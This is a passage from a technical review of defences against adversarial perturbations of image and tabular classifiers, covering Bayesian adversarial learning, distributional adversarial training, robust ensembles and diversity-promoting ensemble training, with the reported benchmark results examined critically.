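A posterior represents uncertainty about a network's weights, but a defender is also uncertain about what the attacker will do. Adv-BNN leaves out the second kind, and the two rules of Bayesian Adversarial Learning contradict each other. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua proved this contradiction in 2025 and, in the same work, put both kinds of uncertainty into one consistent probability model.

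### A random channel

One approach models the attacker as a random channel that may corrupt a picture before it reaches the network. The channel is a distribution p(x′ | x, θ), the probability that the network receives x′ when the clean picture is x and the weights are θ. It depends on θ because the attacker may know the weights.

The training-time defence assumes that every training picture passes through this channel. The probability of the label y is then an average over everything the channel might produce:

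p(y | x, θ) = E over x′ ~ p(x′ | x, θ) of [ p(y | x′, θ) ]

Multiplying these probabilities over the training set, and then by the prior, gives a robust posterior. Weights get a high posterior probability only if they classify images well under the likely corruptions. After training, the network classifies each image with no extra computation.

This posterior is intractable, so Arce and colleagues approximate it by variational inference. The objective then contains the logarithm of an average over the channel, and estimating its gradient from a few samples gives a biased result. Jensen's inequality provides a lower bound that is easier to train on:

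log E[ p(y | x′, θ) ] ≥ E[ log p(y | x′, θ) ]

With the right-hand side in place of the left, training maximises

E over θ ~ q of [ Σᵢ E over xᵢ′ of [ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ′, θ) ] ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

Each update draws a set of weights and a corrupted version of each picture, and follows the gradient.

The bound also changes what the network learns. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the right class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on two equally likely corrupted versions of a picture. The exact objective, the logarithm of the average probability, is −0.69, while the bound, the average of the logarithms, is −1.20. A small increase in the right class's score improves the exact objective equally for either version, but it improves the bound nine times as much for the version the network gets wrong. This emphasis on successful attacks probably helps in training, although it made the average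 loss a poor objective for attacking an ensemble, where it concentrated on members that were already fooled.

Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which the channel always produces the worst picture within the budget, so there is no average over x′, and training finds the single most probable θ under a flat prior. This is the min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues posed. Keeping the distribution over weights gives something close to Adv-BNN, except that each sampled network has its own worst attack, while Adv-BNN uses one attack chosen against all of them.

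### Inferring the clean picture

The test-time defence trains on clean pictures as usual. When a picture x′ arrives, it uses Bayes' rule to infer which clean pictures could have produced it, and averages the network's predictions for those:

p(x | x′, θ) ∝ p(x′ | x, θ) · p(x)

This needs a model p(x) of clean pictures. Arce and colleagues use 100 random training pictures, so the output is an average of the predictions for those pictures, with more weight on pictures that the channel could plausibly have turned into x′. An "online" version also gives more weight to sampled networks under which x′ is more likely. With Gaussian noise as the channel, a flat p(x) and a single set of network weights, the method becomes randomised smoothing.

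Classifying an MNIST digit this way took about 2.5 seconds instead of 1.6 milliseconds. The training-time defence increased the time per training batch from 2.5 to 4.7 milliseconds.

### Results on MNIST

Arce and colleagues tested small Bayesian convolutional networks at an ℓ2 budget of 2. PGD ran for 50 steps, and the combined attack, adapted from Feng and colleagues, used 25 steps to attack accuracy and 25 to attack uncertainty.

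| Defence | Clean | One-step attack | PGD | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% | 53% |
| Adversarial training, half clean | 87% | 44% | 14% | 60% |
| Noisy one-step attack only | 84% | 72% | 58% | 73% |
| Noisy one-step attack, half clean | 96% | 81% | 67% | 84% |
| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% | 87% |
| Learned attacker only | 59% | 54% | 47% | 55% |
| Learned attacker, half clean | 96% | 81% | 60% | 83% |
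| Test-time inference, online | 89% | 83% | 81% | 84% |

The mixture adds random noise alone 40% of the time and otherwise takes one gradient step, using one of three losses and a budget of 1. The learned attacker is a second network that outputs a mean and a spread for each pixel's perturbation. The two networks train in alternation, with the attacker updated to raise the classifier's loss.

The combined attack was weaker than plain PGD against every network here. Half of its steps aren't designed to cause errors, and raising the uncertainty can undo an error by moving the prediction away from a confidently wrong class. The PGD column has the lowest figure in every row, so it is the best measure of robustness in this table.

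By that measure, the mixture did only 3 points better than the single noisy attack. The standard deviations were 2 and 6 points, so these results don't show that a variety of attacks helps. Test-time inference had the highest accuracy under PGD, 81%, but lost 7 points of clean accuracy. If the random training pictures change between queries, an attack that averages gradients over many draws might also lower the 81% figure.

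Under attack, the networks' uncertainty estimates degraded more than their accuracy. The mixture-trained network still classified 70% of the images correctly under PGD, but its average log loss was 2.88, worse than the 2.30 it would get by giving all ten digits equal probability. The loss was this high because the network gave the true digit almost no probability on many of the images it misclassified.

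### Clean pictures in each batch

Adding clean images to the noisy one-step training raised clean accuracy from 84% to 96% and accuracy under PGD from 58% to 67%. Both also rose with the learned attacker. Elsewhere, adding clean images has usually improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

Mixing clean and attacked pictures in training is an old practice. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) varies the number of attacked pictures in a batch of 32. Four attacked pictures raised accuracy under a one-step attack with a budget of 8 from 27.8% to 69.4%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged at 78.3%. Going beyond 16 gave little extra robustness and lowered clean accuracy by up to another point. But training and testing used the same one-step attack, so these results are little evidence about robustness to PGD. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) recommends adding the clean loss to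 the PGD loss to help maintain clean accuracy. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) describes an early method related to the mixture channel, in which batches combine PGD attacks of every strength from zero steps upwards so that the network stays robust to weak attacks while learning to resist strong ones.

With multi-step attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Tsipras and colleagues measured 79.6% clean and 41.9% robust accuracy after training only on attacked images. Making half of each batch clean images raised clean accuracy to 84.7% and lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%. *NoiLIn* (2021) also reports higher clean accuracy and significantly lower robust accuracy with mixed batches.

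Including clean pictures in training reduced robust accuracy much more on ImageNet. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) tested a very deep network against a 2,000-step attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, with a budget of 16/255. Robust accuracy was 39.2% after training on attacked pictures only and 20.9% with half-clean batches. They traced the difference to batch normalisation, which rescales using the mean and variance of each batch. Clean and attacked pictures have different means and variances, so the values computed from a mixed batch don't suit either kind.

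Xie and Yuille trained a network with separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked pictures. It had 79.3% clean accuracy with the layers for clean pictures and 38.3% robust accuracy with the layers for attacked pictures. But nobody knows in advance whether an incoming picture is clean, so a deployed network has to use one set of layers and may not reach both accuracies.

Arce and colleagues' MNIST network has no batch normalisation, which may be one reason clean images did no harm. MNIST is also an easy dataset. In Tsipras and colleagues' tests at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, half-clean training changed clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points and robust accuracy by about 1 point.

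### How much the random channel adds

The adversarial training baseline also used half-clean batches, so clean pictures can't explain why it had 14% accuracy under PGD while the noisy version had 67%. Arce and colleagues credit the random channel. But 53 points is a lot to attribute to Gaussian noise, and the baseline seems to have trained badly. It correctly classified only 44% of pictures under the kind of one-step attack it had trained on, and its clean accuracy was 9 points below the undefended network's.

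Tsipras and colleagues' half-clean networks, trained on multi-step attacks, had about 99% clean accuracy on MNIST. Their robust accuracy was 88% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 and 60% at 2.5. The robustness figures aren't directly comparable, because Tsipras and colleagues' attack looks weaker: their undefended network kept 46% accuracy at 2.5. Clean accuracy doesn't depend on the attack, so the gap between 99% and 87% suggests that a better baseline was possible.

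Noise may also help by correcting a known fault of one-step training, in which a network can learn to resist the single step without becoming robust. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reports one such network, with 79.9% accuracy under a one-step attack and 0.1% under 20-step PGD. *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares two one-step methods on CIFAR-10 at 10/255. The method that starts from a random point within the budget had 0% robust accuracy, while N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise before the step, had 41.5%. If noise has the same effect on MNIST, training with a multi-step attack and no noise might work as well as the random channel. Arce and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

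They also tested regression, where the network predicts a number from a short list of measurements. The table gives the root-mean-square error on clean inputs and under the most harmful of their four attacks, again at a budget of 2:

| Defence | Wine quality | Energy efficiency | California housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 / 22.47 | 2.32 / 9.73 | 0.20 / 0.76 |
| Adversarial training, half clean | 0.76 / 8.60 | 2.41 / 8.59 | 0.31 / 3.82 |
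| Mixture of attacks | 0.74 / 1.53 | 2.27 / 4.69 | 0.23 / 0.63 |
| Learned attacker, half clean | 0.79 / 0.96 | 2.25 / 5.91 | 0.33 / 0.46 |
| Test-time inference, online | 1.11 / 1.11 | 2.96 / 3.19 | 0.44 / 0.45 |

The training-time defences greatly reduced the damage on the wine data, with little change in clean error. The gains on the other two datasets were smaller, and on the housing data the learned attacker raised clean error by more than half. Adversarial training made the housing model five times worse under attack than it was with no defence, which is another reason to distrust that baseline. Test-time inference had almost the same error with and without an attack, but so would a model that mostly ignored its inputs.

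All of these are small problems, and Arce and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack. Better evidence about uncertain attacks comes from work on CIFAR-10 that uses a single set of weights.

### Training on a distribution of attacks

Dong, Deng and colleagues replaced the worst perturbation of each picture with a worst distribution of perturbations. Their method, adversarial distributional training (ADT), solves

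min over θ of max over p of { E over δ ~ p of [ L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + λ · H(p) }

The expected loss is the same as in Arce and colleagues' Jensen bound, but in ADT the attacker chooses the distribution p to maximize that loss plus an entropy term H(p), which rewards spreading p out. Without the entropy term, the attacker would put all the probability on the worst perturbation, since an average loss can't exceed the maximum, and ADT would become ordinary adversarial training.

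If p can take any form, the solution is proportional to exp(L/λ). Suppose only two perturbations are possible, with losses of 2 and 1. The attacker uses the more harmful one 73% of the time when λ = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time when λ = 0.1.

ADT draws a number from a Gaussian for each colour value in the picture, squeezes it to between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by ε, which keeps the perturbation within the budget. It adjusts the means and spreads of the Gaussians over seven gradient steps. Each step uses five samples, so ADT takes about five times as long as PGD training. A faster version trains a separate network to produce the perturbations.

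With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, ADT raised robust accuracy from 48.3% to 50.6% and left clean accuracy at 86.9%. The fast version had 88.0% clean and 49.8% robust accuracy. These robust accuracies are the shares of images classified correctly under all six attacks tested, which did not include AutoAttack. Against a better-trained baseline with early stopping, the gain under 100-step PGD was only 0.8 points, from 54.2% to 55.0%. ADT's perturbations were about as harmful as PGD's but more varied, so the improvement probably comes from their variety.

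### Uncertainty in the features

Dong, Yu and colleagues model the variation in a network's internal features instead of in the pixels. Their 2024 method, uncertainty-aware distributional adversarial training (UAD-AT), reuses pictures that PGD has already produced. For each training picture, it takes five intermediate steps of the current attack and also uses attacks from the previous three passes through the data. It measures how much the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the features vary across these pictures, and then randomly shifts the attacked features f by similar amounts:

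f̃ = (σ + a·s_σ) · (f − μ)/σ + (μ + b·s_μ)

Here s_σ and s_μ are the measured variations, and a and b are random draws from a standard normal distribution. Training uses a TRADES-style penalty to match the predictions for these features to those for a "benign" version of the picture, made by taking one step that lowers the loss. Two more penalties match the feature statistics and the input gradients of the two versions. The finished classifier is a single network with no randomness, so AutoAttack is a suitable test. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

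| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.5% | 48.9% |
| TRADES with arbitrary random shifts around the attacked features | 82.3% | 47.9% |
| TRADES with measured variation from ten random starts | 85.2% | 50.4% |
| TRADES with UAD-AT's measured variation | 85.3% | 50.4% |
| Full UAD-AT | 86.8% | 51.9% |

Modelling the attack's variation accounts for about two thirds of the gain in clean accuracy and half the gain in robustness. Arbitrary noise didn't help, so the shifts need to resemble the variation among real attacks. Running PGD from ten random starting points worked equally well but took 22 minutes per pass through the data instead of 3.

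The full method also uses separate batch normalisation layers for clean and attacked images, and only the clean layers at test time. This may explain some of its higher clean accuracy.

A November 2026 revision, EvoUAD-AT, searches for harmful feature statistics instead of estimating their spread from past attacks. For each image, it samples candidates from a distribution, selects the ones that are most harmful to the current network, and moves the distribution towards them. It keeps the search settings from one pass to the next. Dong, Yu and colleagues report that this version has higher clean and robust accuracy than existing methods.

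The 2024 method improved accuracy much less on larger networks trained with extra data. With a WideResNet-28-10 and a million synthetic images, it raised clean accuracy from 91.1% to 91.5% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.4% to 64.0%. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, the gains were 0.1 points in clean accuracy and 0.6 points under AutoAttack. Varied attacks probably substitute partly for more training data, so they help less when data are plentiful.

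## Averaging the predictions of several robust networks

One can give several networks ordinary adversarial training from different random starting weights, then average their output probabilities. This requires neither a posterior nor a model of the attacker. *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context* (Saligrama and Leclerc, 2020) proposed using such an ensemble mainly to recover clean accuracy.

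### Weaker training for each member

A network trained against a smaller perturbation budget is more accurate on clean images but less robust. Saligrama and Leclerc try to recover the lost robustness by averaging several such networks. For robustness at a budget of ε, they train K networks at a smaller budget α and average their predictions equally. They look for the smallest α at which the ensemble is as robust at ε as a single network trained at ε.

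Their argument that averaging helps starts from Jensen's inequality: for a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the loss of the average is at most the average loss. If pⱼ stands for the probabilities from member j, then for any perturbation δ

L( (1/K) · Σ pⱼ(x + δ), y ) ≤ (1/K) · Σ L( pⱼ(x + δ), y )

This holds for every δ within the budget, including the one that makes the left side largest. The ensemble's worst-case loss is therefore at most the largest average loss that a single perturbation can cause. That in turn is at most the average of the members' own worst-case losses, which allow a different perturbation against each member:

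max over δ of (1/K) · Σ L( pⱼ(x + δ), y ) ≤ (1/K) · Σ max over δ of L( pⱼ(x + δ), y )

Suppose an ensemble has two members and there are two classes. Perturbation A lowers the first member's probability for the right class to 0.2 and leaves the second's at 0.8, while B does the reverse. Each member has a worst-case loss of 1.61 on its own. Under either perturbation, their average loss is 0.92, because neither perturbation fools both members. The loss of the averaged prediction is lower, at 0.69.

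This guarantee is weaker than the proposal needs, partly because it concerns loss rather than accuracy. If an attack leaves three members with probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 for the correct class, two members are right, but the average is 0.38 and the ensemble is wrong. The inequality still holds, because the averaged prediction has a loss of 0.96, while the members' average loss is 1.40.

The inequality also compares the ensemble only with its own average member. An ensemble of eight networks trained at a budget of 0.22 will have a worst-case loss at 0.5 no higher than its members' average, but it may not match a single network trained at 0.5. The inequality holds even for networks without adversarial training, and an ensemble of those had 94% clean and 0% robust accuracy in Saligrama and Leclerc's workshop slides, so experiments are needed to measure how much robustness averaging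 adds.

Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, point out that most theory about ensembles is limited in this way, because it compares them with their average member. They prove a result about errors instead of loss for an ensemble of two simple networks, on pairs of similar pictures from different classes, which adversarial training makes harder to separate. On such pairs, the ensemble makes fewer errors in expectation than a single network if, at least 42.5% of the time, each network is right about one picture with high confidence and wrong about the other with lower confidence. The confident right answers then tend to outweigh the less confident wrong ones. But the pictures are fixed in advance, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who chooses perturbations against the ensemble.

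### Results for eight networks

Saligrama and Leclerc tested the idea with ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, using ℓ2 budgets:

| Classifier | Clean | Attack at 0.22 | Attack at 0.35 | Attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard network | 94.64% | 13.5% | 2.57% | 0.44% |
| One trained at 0.22 | 92.86% | 81.24% | 71.71% | 59.47% |
| One trained at 0.5 | 88.30% | 81.31% | 78.11% | 68.73% |
| Eight trained at 0.22 | 93.95% | 83.95% | 78.92% | 68.79% |

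The eight weakly trained networks match the robustness of the single network trained at 0.5, and their clean accuracy is 5.65 points higher. (The 6.4% increase reported in the paper is relative to the single network's 88.30%.) Their clean accuracy is within 0.7 points of the standard network's.

Most of the gain in clean accuracy comes from the weaker training, which adds 4.56 points before any averaging. Averaging adds only 1.09 points of clean accuracy but 9.3 points of robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which makes the weaker training acceptable.

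Averaging the predictions of an ensemble can also improve robustness. An ensemble of eight networks trained with a budget of 0.5 reached 89.36% clean and 73.08% robust accuracy. Lowering the training budget to 0.22 raises clean accuracy by about 4.6 points for both a single network and the ensemble, but it lowers robust accuracy by 9.3 points for the single network and only 4.3 points for the ensemble.

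Saligrama and Leclerc conclude that an ensemble's members need only about half the training budget of a single network. But the advantage shrinks at larger budgets. Eight networks trained at 0.22 were equivalent to one trained at 0.5, a ratio of 2.3, while eight trained at 0.5 were equivalent to one trained at 0.88, a ratio of 1.8.

The benefit of adding members fades quickly. The table shows the results for members trained at 0.5. The last column is a prediction from the earlier variance formula, in which K members remove a fraction 1 − 1/K of the variation that averaging can remove. The prediction assumes a maximum gain of 5 points.

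| Members | Clean | Robust | Gain in robust accuracy | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.30% | 68.73% | | |
| 2 | 88.92% | 71.19% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 89.07% | 72.53% | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 89.36% | 73.08% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 89.28% | 73.34% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 16 | 89.18% | 73.37% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The close match may be partly luck, since accuracy and variance are different quantities. But it suggests that averaging mostly removes chance differences between training runs, and that even an unlimited number of ensemble members would improve on sixteen by less than half a percentage point. Clean accuracy hardly changes after four members.

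### How far to trust the numbers

Saligrama and Leclerc attacked the networks using PGD with only seven steps, according to their slides, and left other attacks to future work. More steps would lower all the robust accuracies, and possibly the ensemble's most. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) found that a jointly trained pair of networks lost accuracy faster than a single network as they added attack steps, although the pair stayed about 7 points ahead. The ensemble trained at 0.22 leads the single network by only 0.06 points at a budget of 0.5, so it would fall behind if more steps lowered its accuracy even slightly more than the single network's.

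The reported figures are also the "best configurations found over 5 runs". Saligrama and Leclerc trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested on the remaining 10,000, so they seem to have had no separate images for choosing α. If they chose α on the test set, the match would look slightly better than it is.

According to Bunzel, the ten most robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard for this budget average 93.8% clean accuracy, almost the same as the ensemble. Their average robust accuracy of 76.4% is higher than the ensemble's, even under AutoAttack. The eight ResNet-18s fall far short of the best robust accuracy, but many of the leaderboard models are larger networks, so the gap doesn't show that averaging is a poor method.

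### Joining features instead of predictions

Saligrama and Leclerc's other scheme tries to use the fragile features that adversarial training discards. It takes one robust network and one with almost no adversarial training, removes their last layers, and places their internal features side by side. A new last layer then learns to classify from both sets of features, using adversarial training, while the rest of both networks stays fixed. (A simpler alternative, mixing the output probabilities of a standard and a robust network, comes later.)

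An earlier paper, *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019), joined standard and robust networks in the last layer to improve clean accuracy on ten datasets, and found both kinds of feature useful for this. Saligrama and Leclerc wanted to keep the robustness as well.

Their composite combined a network trained at a budget of 0.4 with one trained at 0.05. It had 91.36% clean accuracy and 67.95% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5. Averaging its predictions with those of a second composite, whose robust network was trained at 0.3, raised these to 91.61% and 69.99%, with 90% of the weight on the first composite. Together, the four networks beat the single network trained at 0.5 by 3.3 points on clean accuracy and 1.3 points on robust accuracy.

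The fragile features may contribute little to these gains. Saligrama and Leclerc trained the robust half at 0.4 but don't report such a network's accuracy alone. Interpolating between their networks trained at 0.22 and 0.5 suggests about 89.9% clean and 65.4% robust accuracy, so the single composite gained roughly 1.4 points of clean accuracy and 2.5 of robust accuracy. Averaging two networks trained at 0.5 gained 0.6 and 2.5, so the fragile features would account for less than a point of either gain.

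Saligrama and Leclerc also compare the schemes by average accuracy over all budgets from 0 to 0.5, since nobody knows in advance how strong an attack will be. The pair of composites scored 78.3% and the eight-network ensemble 78.1%. These scores match the table only if each interval between budgets is assigned the accuracy at its upper end, which leaves clean accuracy out of the score. Averaging the accuracies at both ends instead reverses the order, with about 82.5% for the ensemble and 81.9% for the composites.

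Liu and Zhao (2021), in *Towards Both Accurate and Robust Neural Networks without Extra Data*, combined the two schemes and tested them much more thoroughly. They trained six networks at ℓ∞ budgets from 3/255 to 8/255, joined their features, and trained a new last layer on both clean and attacked pictures. The attacks targeted the whole combined model. These are the results against one network trained at 8/255:

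| Dataset | One network, clean / AutoAttack | Six joined networks, clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.77% / 52.08% | 90.93% / 53.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.68% / 26.59% | 70.54% / 27.36% |

Clean accuracy rises by 5.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.9 on CIFAR-100, with no loss of robustness measured under AutoAttack. This is good evidence that combining weakly and strongly trained networks can recover clean accuracy.

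A fully standard network contributed very little. Adding one to a network trained at 8/255 raised clean accuracy from 85.2% to 86.3% and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.1% to 52.4%. Adding a third network, trained at 4/255, raised clean accuracy to 90.0% and lowered accuracy under PGD by only another half point. Liu and Zhao attribute this to differences in how much each network's output scores change under attack. They left out networks trained below 3/255, whose scores change so much that they can outweigh the stable scores of the others.

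### The choice of combining rule

Most of these ensembles average their members' probabilities, and the alternatives seem no better. Deng and Mu tested ten ensembles of eight small networks on CIFAR-10, most of them trained with penalties that make members differ. They combined each ensemble's predictions in two ways, by averaging the members' probabilities and by taking the highest probability that any member gave each class. Averaging was more robust to AutoAttack for all ten ensembles, by 1 to 27 points. Taking the maximum lets an attacker succeed by making a single member very confident in a wrong answer.

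Grefenstette and colleagues tried using a small extra network to weight the ensemble's members separately for each image, and found it no better than equal weights. Averaging raw scores instead of probabilities lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point in an ensemble of four networks.

*Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) argues for a majority vote instead, on the grounds that blending probabilities or scores had failed to improve robustness in earlier work. A vote among three robust networks, each trained by a different method, had 57.32% robust accuracy. That figure depends on how well the attack copes without a useful gradient, since a vote changes only when a member's answer flips. Saligrama and Leclerc's averages of independently trained robust networks did improve robustness, so the earlier failures don't show that averaging itself is at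 fault.

### One larger network for the same computation

Training and running eight networks takes eight times the computation and memory of one. The training can run on separate machines, but every prediction needs all eight networks. Saligrama and Leclerc compare their ensemble only with a single ResNet-18, so its advantage might come simply from having more weights.

For ordinary networks, size explains much of the benefit of averaging. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that one larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy, uncertainty estimates and performance on unfamiliar kinds of data. They didn't study adversarial attacks.

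Grefenstette and colleagues had made the comparison for adversarial training in 2018, on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Their wider network had about as many weights as two ordinary ones:

| Classifier | Clean | PGD, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 84% | 44% |
| One wider network | 85% | 47% |
| Two trained separately, averaged | not given | 47% |
| Two trained jointly, averaged | 87% | 52% |

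Averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks raised robust accuracy by 3 points, close to the 2.5-point gain in Saligrama and Leclerc's experiment. The wider network, equal in size to the pair, gained just as much, so plain averaging had no advantage over it under this attack.

Training the pair jointly added 5 points. In joint training, the attacker perturbs each picture to fool the averaged prediction, and both members learn from the loss of that average. The members no longer need to be good classifiers individually. In a jointly trained ensemble of four, the members' individual clean accuracies were between 49% and 79%, while the ensemble's was 87.6%. Grefenstette and colleagues attacked this ensemble in several ways, including an attack on the average of the members' separate losses. The strongest attack left 49.7% robust accuracy, compared with 43.9% for the most robust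 member alone.

Joint training helped much less in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Five ResNet-18s trained together had 82.6% clean accuracy and 51.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD at the same budget. A single ResNet-152, with slightly more weights in total, had 82.7% and 52.3%. Both were only about a point better than one ResNet-18. The two papers used different networks and training schedules, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

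Zhang and colleagues did better with MRBoost, which adds one network at a time. As in BARRE, each new network starts from the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole ensemble so far. The loss function raises the right class's score and lowers the wrong classes' scores. After five rounds, MRBoost had 86.2% clean and 54.4% robust accuracy, up from 81.3% and 51.9% after the first round. It beat the single network of similar size by 3.5 points on clean accuracy and 2.1 on robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues don't know why adding networks in sequence works better than training a large model all at once.

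The most relevant comparison for recovering clean accuracy comes from Liu and Zhao, who trained a very wide network that takes 1.5 times as much computation as their six joined networks:

| Classifier, CIFAR-10 | Operations per picture | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained at 8/255 | 5.2 billion | 85.2% | 54.1% |
| One trained at random budgets, 3/255 to 8/255 | 5.2 billion | 89.0% | 49.7% |
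| One very wide network trained at 8/255 | 47.0 billion | 87.7% | 54.1% |
| Six joined networks | 31.4 billion | 91.0% | 53.9% |

Extra width recovered 2.5 points of clean accuracy, less than half as much as the six networks did. Varying the attack budget within a single network raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness by about as much, so training on weaker attacks doesn't fully explain the ensemble's gain.

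The wide network could also have been trained at a smaller budget. For the ordinary network, reducing the budget from 8/255 to 6/255 raised clean accuracy by 3.4 points and lowered accuracy under PGD by 5.3. If the wide network behaved the same way, it would reach 91% clean accuracy but only about 49% robust accuracy. Combining networks trained at different budgets therefore probably provides a benefit that extra width can't. But Liu and Zhao ran this comparison only under PGD, and nobody has run an equivalent one for Saligrama and Leclerc's average of eight equally trained networks.

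### Decision trees for detecting network intrusions

Researchers have also used adversarially trained ensembles outside image classification. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, applied one to intrusion detection, where a classifier flags malicious records of network traffic. An attacker tries to alter a malicious record so that the classifier labels it normal.

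Alatawi used about 6.3 million traffic records and made adversarial examples with eight standard attacks. All of them targeted one neural network, and Alatawi then tried the results on other classifiers, so the attacks succeeded only if they transferred. On average they fooled the undefended classifiers 56% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 41%, but the reported detection rates fit 56%.)

Ensembles without adversarial training didn't help much. Majority voting let through 60% of the altered records, averaging probabilities let through 55%, and a learned combining rule let through 52%. Under PGD, these ensembles let through nearly all the altered records. This agrees with the results for images, where averaging standard networks gave no robustness.

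The adversarially trained ensemble combines several copies of LightGBM, a method that builds a sequence of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Only 3% of attack attempts against it succeeded. Seven of the eight attacks never succeeded, and the other succeeded 27% of the time.

These figures are weak evidence of how well the ensemble would withstand a direct attack, because Alatawi tested it only on transferred examples. Alatawi also trained the ensemble on examples from the same eight attacks, made against the same neural network, with "adversarial" as a separate class. A second classifier identified, with 97% accuracy, which attack had produced an altered record, so the attacks evidently leave distinctive traces. The ensemble may have learned to detect those traces without becoming harder to fool in other ways.

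Combining several copies also seems to have added little. Alatawi's overall score runs from 0 to 1 and combines classification performance with resistance to attack. A single adversarially trained LightGBM model, itself an ensemble of 100 trees, scored 0.95, and the ensemble of several copies scored 0.98. Most of the improvement over the undefended classifiers therefore probably came from training on adversarial examples.

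## Training ensemble members to fail differently

Averaging the predictions of separately trained robust networks adds only a few points of robustness, probably because the networks share many weaknesses. Several research groups have therefore tried to train ensemble members to have different weaknesses. They reason that adversarial examples transfer between networks that rely on the same features, so a perturbation that fools one member should not fool others that rely on different features. The members could then keep the fragile features that adversarial training discards, which would also give the ensemble high clean accuracy.

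Adversarial examples do transfer between ordinary networks. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made adversarial examples against ordinary CIFAR-10 ensembles and tested them on a separate ensemble of eight ResNet-20s. Its accuracy fell from 94.4% to 9.7% at a perturbation budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255, and to 0% at 0.02. The step from low transfer to robustness is the weaker part of the argument.

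### Low transfer and shared weaknesses

An attacker who knows the whole ensemble can search for a perturbation that fools every member. Such a perturbation may exist even if attacks on individual members don't transfer to the others.

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both currently 0. Two ensemble members have the scores 0.8 + x₁ + x₂ and 0.8 + x₁ − x₂, and each is right when its score is positive. The attacker can change each number by up to 1. The best attack on the first member lowers both numbers to −1, which reduces its score to −1.2 but leaves the second member's at 0.8. The best attack on the second member also leaves the first at 0.8, so neither attack transfers. But lowering x₁ alone to −1 reduces both scores to −0.2, making both members wrong.

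The two gradients in this example are perpendicular. In general, some small change lowers every member's score unless a weighted average of the members' gradients is zero. A picture has thousands of colour values and an ensemble has only a few members, so the gradients are unlikely to cancel by chance.

Differences between members do make attacks harder. Attacking both members at once lowers each score by 1, while attacking one alone lowers its score by 2. As a rough estimate for larger ensembles, suppose that eight linear members have gradient entries of equal size with independent random signs. An ℓ∞ attack then lowers their average score only 27% as much as it would if the members were identical, so the attacker needs a budget about 3.7 times as large. This gain is useful, but ordinary networks fail at such small budgets that even a fourfold increase may not make the ensemble robust.

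### Four measures of difference

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), from Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, compares the probabilities that members give to the wrong classes. It ignores the right class so that every member can stay accurate. For each picture, it rescales each member's list of wrong-class probabilities to length 1 and makes these lists the columns of a matrix M. The diversity is

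D = det(MᵀM)

D is 0 if two members have the same list and 1 if all the lists are perpendicular. If one member gives three wrong classes the probabilities (0.2, 0.1, 0) and another gives them (0.1, 0.2, 0), the cosine of the angle between the lists is 0.8, so D is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. If the lists are (0.3, 0, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0), D is 1.

Training minimises the members' total cross-entropy minus α·H + β·log D, where H is the entropy of the averaged prediction and D measures the members' diversity. Pang and colleagues prove that the diversity term needs the entropy term, because without it the ideal solution gives the right class a probability of 1 and leaves no probability for the wrong classes. With α = 2, the value they used for three members on CIFAR-10, their formula gives the right class a probability of about 59%. Each member ideally divides the rest among three wrong classes that no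 other member uses. ADP therefore makes an ensemble unconfident even on clean training images.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, compare input gradients instead. If gₐ is the gradient of member a's loss with respect to the picture, their gradient alignment loss is

GAL = log Σ over pairs a < b of exp( cos(gₐ, g_b) )

The cosine is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. With three members, GAL is 2.10 if all the gradients point the same way and 1.10 if they are perpendicular. Its lowest possible value is 0.60, when each pair is 120 degrees apart. At those angles, three gradients of equal length average to zero, so training for a low GAL can also cause gradient masking.

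Two members' gradients may be perpendicular at the original picture but more closely aligned elsewhere within the perturbation budget. *TRS* (2021) therefore penalizes large gradients as well as similar ones. The penalty on large gradients is meant to make each member's loss smoother. *TRS* averages both penalties over all pairs of members and adds the result to the members' average cross-entropy.

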